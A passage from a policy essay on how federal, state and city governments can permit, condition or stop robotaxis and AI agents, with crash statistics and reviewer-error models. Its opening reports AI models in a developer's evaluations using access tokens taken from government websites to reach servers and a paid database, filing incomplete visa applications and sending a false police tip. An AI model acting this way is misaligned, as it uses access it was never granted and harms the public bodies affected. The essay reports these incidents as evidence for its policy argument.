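The same review found cases involving federal, state and local government websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) does not name the agencies, partly at their request. In one case, a model took working access tokens from the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind it. In another, a model used a token from a state agency's public dashboard to reach a database without paying the fee. Novaknown, citing a New York Times report, says agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which processed none of them.

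Anthropic says that these cases had minimal real-world impact, that it notified each agency and that it briefed the White House. It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works. The company chose this halt and set its terms, and no city could have ordered one as broad. Philadelphia had no right to be heard and could only object that it was told late.

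### What each level can do today

The most active federal body on agents is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards but cannot enforce them. Its AI centre launched a programme on agents in February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that businesses would be slow to adopt agents if they lacked confidence in them. The programme supports industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on security and identity. Its guidelines are voluntary (NIST, *AI Agent Standards Initiative*, 2026).

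Work on agent identity comes closest to giving agents a number plate. If an agent had to prove which company ran it and on whose authority it acted, a police website could block it or flag its tips. NIST took comments on a concept paper in the spring, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a series on how agents should identify themselves and obtain authorisation. A voluntary system would identify only the companies willing to use it and would miss the people most worth identifying.

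In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with what the government now calls "super intelligence" agents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises companies to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. Philadelphia wanted companies to coordinate with affected parties sooner. The practices are written mainly for companies that train or test agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". Responsibilities after an incident are still undecided, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists those of developers, deployers and users among the subjects for future work.

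Voluntary standards can gain legal force later. Texas's HB 149, for example, gives a company a defence if it finds its own violation while substantially complying with NIST's guidance on AI risk. A jury deciding whether a company was careless may also ask why it ignored a well-known federal standard.

Where an agent does work that already needs a licence, a government body already has the power to permit or forbid it. States license doctors and therapists, and two have used that authority in opposite ways. Illinois barred AI from providing therapy in August 2025. In January 2026 Utah began letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and after that the AI can renew prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. At the federal level, the Food and Drug Administration reviews some medical software,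 and financial regulators hold banks and brokers responsible for what their systems do.

State attorneys general can act without any AI statute. Eight of them sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on policies for the whole industry.

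Such suits come after the harm and can take years. But a settlement with a few states may change the product for everyone, since a company would rather not keep a less safe version in other states and have to defend that choice to a jury. The suits could also continue whichever side wins in Congress, because even H.R. 9925 would leave in place general laws that do not target AI developers.

### What is left for cities

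Cities can set some conditions on AI agents because they can refuse to buy them. San José helped start the GovAI Coalition, through which local governments share contract terms and a standard form on which vendors describe how their AI systems work and how well they perform. A vendor that wants the contract has to fill in the form. Cities don't need new authority from the state to set these conditions, but the conditions cover only the agents that cities themselves use.

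New York City's Local Law 144 goes further by regulating private employers. An employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants in the city unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias in the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must also notify applicants. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

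Compliance has been poor. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 with a published audit. The law covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does so. An applicant therefore cannot tell whether an employer that publishes nothing is breaking the law or is not covered by it. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems.

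Still, Local Law 144 shows that a city can regulate the use of software made elsewhere through the local people who use it. New York City can set rules for ranking applicants for jobs in the city, even if the model that ranks them has no fixed location.

Cities have also restricted the use of facial recognition without stopping anyone from making the software. San Francisco barred its own agencies from using it in 2019, and Portland, Oregon, extended a ban to private businesses in places open to the public in 2020. But police can get around such bans. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that San Francisco police had asked other agencies to run searches for them.

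Cities can use zoning to block data centres, which can protect their water, power lines and quiet. But this does not control which AI agents their residents use, because a data centre in the next county serves them equally well. Tucson's council unanimously rejected a large data centre called Project Blue in August 2025, and the developer went on with plans to build outside the city limits.

Some cities can also go to court. California lets the attorneys of its largest cities sue under the state's unfair-competition law, and San Francisco's city attorney did so in 2024 against websites that make fake nude images with AI. Several of the sites later went offline. The city was able to reach a product with no local presence, but it used a power that the state granted and can revoke.

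### Developers and deployers

Most of the powers that work today bind deployers, such as employers, clinics and police departments, which governments can locate and penalize. Rules on developers are much harder for a lower level of government to justify, because they affect users in other places, and much harder to enforce if the company is abroad.

Serious faults in a model should be handled by the developer and whoever regulates it. A city can fine an employer whose agent rejects older applicants, but it cannot expect ten thousand employers to find and repair a flaw that all their agents share, just as Austin's school district could not repair Waymo's software. In the robotaxi cases, the same company developed and deployed the system, which made California's job easier. With agents, the company that notices a fault often cannot fix it, so a rule that deployers must report faults to developers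 would be more useful than most audits.

Downloadable models weaken the analogy further. When California restricted Waymo, the company could change every car, but a developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. A federal order to suspend such a model would stop the developer from offering it but would not stop the thousands of people already running it, some of them outside the country. Rules on deployers still apply to the ordinary businesses among them. Criminals will ignore those rules, and no level of government has a licensing scheme that reaches them.

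National security, by contrast, makes federal oversight more likely. The ride-hailing cases may be a poor guide to models that can find flaws in military software, since nobody thought Austin's fingerprint rule affected the balance of power with China. The federal government also has tools that need no new law. oracore.dev's *Anthropic's model shutdown shows safety can bite back* describes an export-control order on foreign nationals' access to Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's most capable model. The company says the order forced it to turn the model off for all users worldwide. No state has a comparable power to stop a developer. But export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they would be poorly suited to dealing with an agent that files false police tips in Philadelphia.

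### Predictions to the end of 2028

The confidence levels are judgements, and the evidence does not support much precision.

| Level | Prediction | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, over developers | Congress gives a federal body explicit power to block or suspend a dangerous frontier model | 55% | No such law by the end of 2028 |
| Federal, over deployers | Businesses need no federal permit to put a general-purpose agent to work | 90% | A law or agency rule that requires one |
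| Sector regulators | Agents that do licensed work, such as prescribing, answer to the regulator that already covers that work | 85% | A new AI agency takes over their approval in medicine or finance |
| States, over deployers | States keep the power to regulate how businesses use agents | 80% | A federal law that overrides state rules on AI in both hiring and lending |
| States, over cities | At least three more states ban local rules on AI use as broadly as Texas does | 60% | Fewer than three do |
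| Cities | No city can keep a general-purpose agent from its residents | 95% | A court upholds a city's permit requirement for offering one |
| Courts | Website owners can shut agents out of password-protected accounts even if the customer consents | 65% | Congress, the Supreme Court or most appeals courts that rule on it decide that consent is enough |

The first prediction is the most uncertain. A decade of failed bills on driverless cars suggests that Congress will agree on the need for a national rule and then not pass one. But some frontier AI developers are asking for federal authority over themselves, members of both parties have been negotiating over it, and the national-security interest is much stronger than it was for driverless cars. Any law would still need Republican votes and President Trump's signature. The odds that Congress passes one seem slightly better than even, and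 a serious incident would raise them quickly.

A federal permit for deployers is far less likely because there would be so many of them. The FAA can examine drone operators one at a time, but a shop that uses an agent to answer email is not worth examining individually. A permit office for every such shop would either approve everything or cause severe delays across the economy. Regulators will instead look at what the agent does. The pattern of the eight cases applies most directly here, since medical boards and banking regulators already enforce licences, as New York City's taxi commission did.

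States will probably keep their authority over deployers for much the same reason. They already regulate employment, insurance and consumer sales, and even the House bill that would remove their authority over developers leaves most of these powers in place. States may not use them fully, though. Colorado weakened its own AI law, and other states may do the same under pressure from Washington or employers.

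The forecast that states will bar cities from regulating agents is based on ride-hailing, where some forty states overrode local rules within a few years. This forecast is less certain because ride-hailing companies lobbied legislatures in response to city rules. Few cities have tried to regulate agents, so companies may not bother to seek the same protection. If a dozen large cities copied Local Law 144 and enforced it properly, state bans would probably follow.

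The prediction that cities will have no veto is the safest in the table. Even if every state legislature were friendly to cities, a city would have no practical way to keep out a service that its residents can reach from a phone. This prediction does not cover agents that control machines. A delivery robot, for example, needs a pavement, so the cases about scooters and robotaxis apply to it.

The prediction about websites is based on the 2016 Facebook decision and Chesney's order. It could be wrong if judges decide that an agent is no different from a browser, or if Congress decides that large sites are using computer-fraud law to keep out competitors. If it is right, Amazon and a few other companies will make many of the daily decisions about what agents may do, without having been chosen by voters at any level of government.

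## Whether local vetoes make deployment safer

A local veto adds a reviewer that can refuse a system. This makes people safer if the reviewer stops dangerous systems that others would have approved, and less safe if it mostly refuses systems that would have reduced injuries. Every reviewer approves some dangerous systems and refuses some beneficial ones, so the effect on safety depends on how often the local reviewer makes each mistake and who has already checked the system.

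### What another reviewer adds

Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, studied the same problem in organisations that choose projects. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and how an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how those errors combine. The paper compares hierarchies, where a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, where any one decision-maker can approve it.

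Suppose that each reviewer approves 90% of safe systems and 30% of unsafe ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently. These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for robotaxi regulators. If three reviewers must all approve, 72.9% of safe systems (0.9³) and 2.7% of unsafe ones (0.3³) pass. If one approval is enough, a system fails only when all three refuse it, so 99.9% of safe systems and 65.7% of unsafe ones pass.

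| Rule | Safe systems that pass | Unsafe systems that pass |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 90% | 30% |
| All three must approve | 72.9% | 2.7% |
| Any one approval is enough | 99.9% | 65.7% |
| Two of the three must approve | 97.2% | 21.6% |
| All three must approve, but they share a blind spot | 72.9% | 20.2% |

A majority vote is less likely than a single reviewer to approve an unsafe system or to block a safe one. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require, given the cost of each extra evaluation. But levels of government don't decide by majority vote, so a city and Congress cannot together outvote a state.

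Requiring more approvals also has diminishing returns. Out of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, one reviewer blocks 70 of the unsafe systems and 10 of the safe ones. A second blocks 21 more unsafe systems and 9 more safe ones. A third blocks only 6 more unsafe systems and 8 more safe ones, so adding a third reviewer is worthwhile only if an unsafe system does more damage than a safe one prevents.

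In California, a robotaxi company already needs approval from the DMV and the CPUC, so a city with a veto would be the third reviewer. In Texas before May 2026, the city would have been the first. Under the model, the case for a local veto is therefore much stronger in Texas, which forbade one, than in California.

The last row of the table drops the assumption that reviewers make independent mistakes. Suppose 20 of every 100 unsafe systems have a fault that no reviewer tests for, so all three approve them. Each reviewer also approves one in eight of the other 80, which keeps its approval rate for unsafe systems at 30%. Requiring three approvals then lets through about 20% of unsafe systems instead of 2.7%, and it still rejects more than a quarter of the safe ones.

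Reviewers who read the same safety case will all miss whatever it leaves out. San Francisco and, apparently, the DMV missed the same problem with Cruise. A city's review adds the most when the city has its own evidence, such as a fire department's call log. A city that refuses for a reason unrelated to safety, such as protecting drivers' jobs, blocks safe and unsafe systems at the same rate, so fewer systems go into service but their average risk stays the same.

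A company can also look for a friendlier reviewer, as Uber did when it moved its test cars to Arizona. If it only needs somewhere to start, approval from any one of the fifty states is enough, as under the table's "any one approval" rule. But if it wants to operate in a particular city, the city, the state and Congress can each be an obstacle.

### Where the harm falls

The economist Wallace Oates gave the standard argument for local decisions in his 1972 decentralization theorem, part of the theory he later surveyed in *An Essay on Fiscal Federalism* (1999). According to the theorem, letting each place choose its own level of a public service is at least as good as imposing any single level on all of them, provided that the service affects only the people in the place that provides it and local governments can provide it as cheaply as the national government can.

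Local control suits limits on robotaxi fleets fairly well. If one town would be best off with 200 cars and another, which has narrower streets, would be best off with 40, a national cap of 120 is wrong for both. The same goes for kerb space, noise from drone hubs and closing streets for a parade.

The theorem is about what people want, but some of these disputes are about facts. Two towns can reasonably want different numbers of cars. If they disagree about whether the software recognises cyclists, though, one of them is wrong, and there is no reason for each to run a separate test.

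It also assumes that the effects stay local. *Optimal fiscal federalism* describes three later models, all of which suggest that spillovers must be fairly small for local decisions to be more efficient than central ones. But *Revisiting the “Decentralization Theorem”* (2007) shows that where local governments choose to spend more on a public good than the central government would, larger spillovers can make decentralization look better, because residents also benefit from what their neighbours provide. California's freeway order had a similar spillover when it led Waymo to stop in Phoenix and Miami too.

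A city's veto does little to protect its residents when the harm comes from elsewhere. Suppose a country has 100 cities of equal size. In each, people using an AI agent cause 100 units of harm, which spreads evenly across the country, and gain 50 units of benefit, which stays in the city. A city that bans the agent avoids one unit of harm, still suffers 99 from the other cities' users, and gives up 50 units of benefit. Each city acting alone will therefore allow the agent, even though all of them would be better off if none did.

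A city can avoid nearly all the risk from robotaxis by keeping them off its streets, but a local ban on AI agents doesn't offer the same protection. Philadelphia could not have protected its police website by forbidding its residents to use agents, because the false tip the site received came from a developer's test.

### When one party decides for everyone

Spillovers cause a further problem when several parties can each act alone. In *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider a group whose members all want the common good and can each launch a project that affects everyone. If each member acts on their own judgement, the group launches the project more often than it should.

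This is because the most optimistic member decides. *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from a similar effect at auctions, where the bidder who values the item most wins and may well pay too much.

Suppose that releasing an AI model would do 1 unit of harm, and that five developers independently estimate the value of releasing it, with normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1 unit. A developer releases the model if its estimate is above zero. Each developer has a 16% chance of wrongly releasing it, but the chance that at least one of the five does so is 58%.

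The same arithmetic applies when any one party can block deployment. If the model would do 1 unit of good and five governments each hold a veto, the most pessimistic government decides for all five, and there is a 58% chance that at least one mistakenly blocks the model.

A city's veto over robotaxis rarely blocks a good service elsewhere, because a refusal in Boston does not stop a company from operating in Phoenix. The risk is greater when a service needs several neighbouring authorities to agree. Greater Manchester has ten licensing authorities, and if each independently approved a good service 90% of the time, all ten would approve it only 35% of the time. The British rules reduce this risk by letting the company reapply for a smaller area, which would on average still include nine of the ten. A driverless truck cannot leave out a county in the middle of its route, so county vetoes over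 trucking would be much more damaging than city vetoes over taxis.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest a "principle of conformity", under which a party gives weight to what others in its position would do instead of acting alone. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their paper, argues that people who acted without general consent have mostly done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not support the principle.

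Arizona's experience supports both sides. The state opened its roads early, and an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe. But Waymo has since driven 92 million of its 271 million driverless miles in Phoenix, and more cautious cities can consult that record before they decide.

### How robotaxis compare with human drivers

That record is the best evidence that a veto can reduce safety. The newest figures come from Waymo itself, which reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles up to June 2026, against a benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. If the benchmark is exact, chance variation in the roughly 180 Waymo crashes gives a 95% interval of about 79% to 85% for that reduction.

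For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction is 95%. Waymo had about three of these, compared with 58 expected from the benchmark, so the interval is wider, from roughly 85% to 99%.

The benchmark uses police records and mileage from the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and raises the number of injury crashes for human drivers to allow for the 32% that federal researchers think go unreported. Without that last adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%.

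The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by car insurers, has made an independent comparison. Its study, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contact during that period, so the researchers read the descriptions of 736 crashes and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them to the police.

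Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, over about 222 billion miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower (68% to 89%).

The two comparisons give similar percentage reductions but use very different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues count 1.27. Their figure covers the whole urban area and includes only police-recorded crashes, whereas Waymo's is weighted towards the dense streets where its cars drive. This difference in crash rates matters more than the difference between 81% and 82% to a city estimating how many more injuries a veto would lead to.

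Some of the results by crash type are too uncertain to use. Waymo's rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19% higher than the rate for human drivers, but that was based on three crashes, and the true rate could be anywhere from 62% lower to more than three times as high. Waymo had no fatal crashes in the period, but this is weak evidence because it would have had only about one at the human rate.

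IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes in just over half a million miles.

Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars. Of the 64 Waymo crashes, 31 involved a car with nobody in it, so fewer people could be hurt. This is an advantage for public health, but it doesn't show better driving. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with airbag deployment were also 82% less common.

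The comparisons provide almost no evidence about other companies because both depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily and its competitors do not. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that files federal crash reports. It compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage but cannot produce a crash rate. A city considering a new company would have no comparable evidence that the company's cars were safer than human drivers.

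The crash data also omit some of the harms that cities complain about most, such as a car blocking a fire engine without touching it or passing a school bus without hitting a child. Waymo's crash rates exclude freeways, so they are not evidence against the DMV's finding about construction zones.

The Governors Highway Safety Association's statement *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* criticizes people for expecting driverless cars to be flawless while accepting human drivers' safety record. Smart Cities Dive likewise suggests that news about incidents involving flooded streets and school buses may be overshadowing how safe the cars are compared with human drivers. The criticism is a fair argument against a ban, but a weaker one against making a company correct a known fault that its whole fleet shares.

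### What a year's delay costs in one city

Austin is a good place to estimate how a veto would affect safety because Waymo's mileage there is public. Waymo had driven 15.8 million driverless miles in the city by March 2026 and 21.1 million by June. That is 5.3 million miles in one quarter, or about 21 million a year at that rate. Waymo reports 0.52 injury crashes per million miles for its cars in Austin, compared with 3.25 for the benchmark.

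If human drivers had covered the same 21 million miles, they would have had about 58 more injury crashes, three or four of which would have caused a serious injury or a death. At the average human rate in the IIHS data, drivers covering that distance would have a fatal crash about once every two years, so a year's delay in one city would probably lead to less than one additional death.

The total depends heavily on the assumptions.

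| Assumption | Extra injury crashes in Austin from a year's delay |
|---|---|
| Waymo's own Austin figures | 58 |
| The same, without the adjustment for unreported human crashes | 36 |
| IIHS's human rate for Austin, and its 81% reduction | 24 |
| Waymo's figures, but half the miles are trips nobody would otherwise have driven | 23 |
| IIHS's figures, and half the miles are extra | 9 |
| A new company whose cars are only as safe as the average driver | None |
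| A new company whose cars have twice the human injury rate | 69 fewer |

The IIHS row has a range of 20 to 27 from statistical error alone, which is small compared with the differences between rows.

Extra driving matters because a robotaxi that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds to traffic instead of taking a human driver off the road. One of the ride-hailing studies attributed a rise in deaths to extra driving. On Waymo's figures, its service would cause a net increase in crashes if more than about 80% of its own miles were ones that nobody would otherwise have driven. Waymo misstates this threshold as a rise of more than 80% in total driving, and calls a net increase in crashes unrealistic. Even the correct threshold is unlikely to be reached, but a fleet that spends much of its time cruising empty would lose much of the benefit.

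A one-year veto can lose a city more miles of service than the company would have driven in its first year. A new service starts small, so the loss is small at first, but it grows each year if the delay moves the company's whole expansion back by a year. Suppose a service would have driven 5 million miles in its first year, 12 million in its second and 20 million in its third. After a one-year delay, it drives 17 million miles by the end of the third year instead of 37 million, so the city has lost 20 million miles. A company that arrives later with better software might catch up faster, which would reduce the loss.

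A delay in one city has only a small effect on safety nationwide. When its cars were driving over 4 million miles a week across all its cities, Waymo estimated that they prevented one serious-injury crash every eight days, or about 46 a year. Waymo also cites a RAND Corporation model in which releasing cars slightly better than human drivers prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. That argument holds only if someone has checked that the first cars are better than human drivers.

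### Who found the fault, and who could act

The benefit to weigh against these costs is that a local or state power might have caught some faults or ended them sooner. The cases differ in who noticed the problem, who had authority over it, and how long the response took.

| Fault | Who found it | Who could restrict the system | Time to a halt, cut or recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber's test software, Tempe | Nobody before a death | State | One day by Uber, eight by the state |
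| Cruise cars obstructing fire crews | The city's fire department | State | About seven months after an early incident |
| Cruise car dragging a pedestrian | Nobody before the crash | State | 22 days |
| Waymo cars passing school buses | The school district's cameras, after a report from Atlanta | Federal regulator | Almost four months |
| Waymo car entering floodwater | Nobody before the loss of a car | Federal regulator | Ten days |
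| Waymo cars in freeway work zones, November 2026 | Road incidents, one involving state police | State | Six days |
| AI model sending a false police tip | The developer | The developer | 72 days |

No city could have restricted any of these systems on its own authority. In two of the seven cases a local body had the best evidence, and both times the response took months. The quickest official responses came from states that already had the power to stop a company and could cite a dramatic event to justify using it. Local governments seem better at noticing a persistent nuisance than at getting anyone to act on it.

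Approval in advance did not catch the Cruise or freeway faults, since both companies held California permits. But the table leaves out any crashes avoided because a regulator turned away a dangerous car, which could make the power to require permits look less useful than it is.

An experiment in Michigan gives some idea of what testing before deployment can reveal. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driverless system, in simulation and on a track. The system showed 6 of the 14 driving competencies they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver. The tests also revealed dangerous situations that nobody had known the system could not handle.

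A car that bad would crash about 150 times in the 50,000 test miles that California requires at each stage, so any competent regulator would notice. A fault that appears once in five million miles has only about a 1% chance of appearing in the same test. Advance approval can separate a terrible system from a good one, but it will usually miss the rare faults that have caused most of the trouble with Waymo. To deal with those faults, a government needs to learn quickly what is happening on the road and be able to act on it.

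### The four powers compared

The four powers that a local government might hold catch different faults, and cost different amounts when officials use them wrongly.

| Power | What it can catch | Cost of using it wrongly | What officials need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Faults that show up in tests or documents | The whole benefit, for as long as nobody changes the decision | The ability to examine software |
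| Condition | Faults that depend on a place or a time of day | Part of the service | Knowledge of local streets and events |
| Stop | Faults that appear in use | The whole benefit until the company can resume | Fast, reliable incident reports |
| Right to be heard | Anything residents and emergency crews notice | Staff time and some delay | Data, and somebody else willing to act |

The case for a veto in advance is much weaker if a city can stop a fleet after it starts operating. A city may be unable to tell whether an applicant is as safe as Waymo or twice as dangerous as human drivers. On the Austin figures, refusing every applicant for a year prevents 69 injury crashes when the company is dangerous and leads to 58 more when it is safe, so it makes sense only if the city thinks at least 46% of applicants are dangerous. If the city can instead stop a dangerous fleet after a month, letting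 it start causes only about six extra injury crashes. Refusing everyone would then make sense only if at least 91% of applicants were dangerous.

One month is optimistic. At that mileage, human drivers would have about six injury crashes a month and the dangerous fleet about eleven. Human drivers would have a month that bad by chance about once in thirty, so a regulator might reasonably wait for more evidence. A new fleet with a tenth of the mileage would have too few crashes for the counts to be useful for a long time, and officials would have to judge individual incidents. IIHS's president, David Harkey, says current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

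For autonomous vehicles, the most useful arrangement is one competent reviewer before launch and the power to stop deployment quickly afterwards, both at state or national level. Requiring a second permit from every city adds little. Cities should have limited power to set conditions on where and when the vehicles operate, because they know where roads flood and when school buses load. They should also get incident data promptly, and a reply by a deadline when they report a fault.

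Even narrow conditions can lead to more crashes. If a third of Waymo's school-day miles in Austin fell in the hours when the school district wanted its cars off the road, pausing them during those hours for a school year would lead to roughly four to nine additional injury crashes, depending on which estimate of the human crash rate is right. Keeping the cars away from particular streets while buses are loading would lead to far fewer.

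A city's right to be heard carries over best to the deployment of AI agents. City staff will often be the first to deal with an agent's mistakes, and a developer can tell them about an incident with almost no effort. Philadelphia needed a legal deadline for that notice. An official channel for staff to report faults to the developer would also help, provided the developer had to answer.

A city can set conditions on the deployment of autonomous AI systems only through its own contracts and, where state law allows, its rules for local businesses. It can stop its own use of a faulty agent, but only the developer, or a government that can give the developer orders, can stop everyone's use.

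Permission power, the power to require approval before release, makes the least sense for an ordinary agent, because a city that refused one would lose the benefit and avoid very little of the harm. It makes more sense for a model whose worst effects nobody could reverse. Once a developer has published a model's weights, an order to stop comes too late, and the most optimistic developer has decided for everyone. Permission power is the only one of the four powers that can prevent the harm in that case, and only a national government could use it effectively. Even a national refusal would not bind developers abroad.

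The strongest reply is that governments will not use a stop power once a service is popular, as many of Uber's regulators found. The California freeway ban only partly answers this point, because most of the service kept running. A city that waits for evidence may also get it only after somebody is hurt. In a state like Texas, where the stop procedure is slow and the company can end it with a certificate, a city's refusal might be the only real protection its residents could get.

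This is a good objection to relying on stop power alone, but it supports something milder than a city veto. A state could license a fleet in stages and make each permit expire unless the company shows that it has fixed the faults local officials reported. Officials would then not have to take away a popular service, because it would shrink automatically if the company failed to show this. London applies a similar rule to growth by requiring fresh consent before a company adds cars. If a state refuses to create any such check, a city veto may be better than nothing for an untested company. For a company with Waymo's record, the Austin figures suggest that a full veto would cause more injuries than it prevented.
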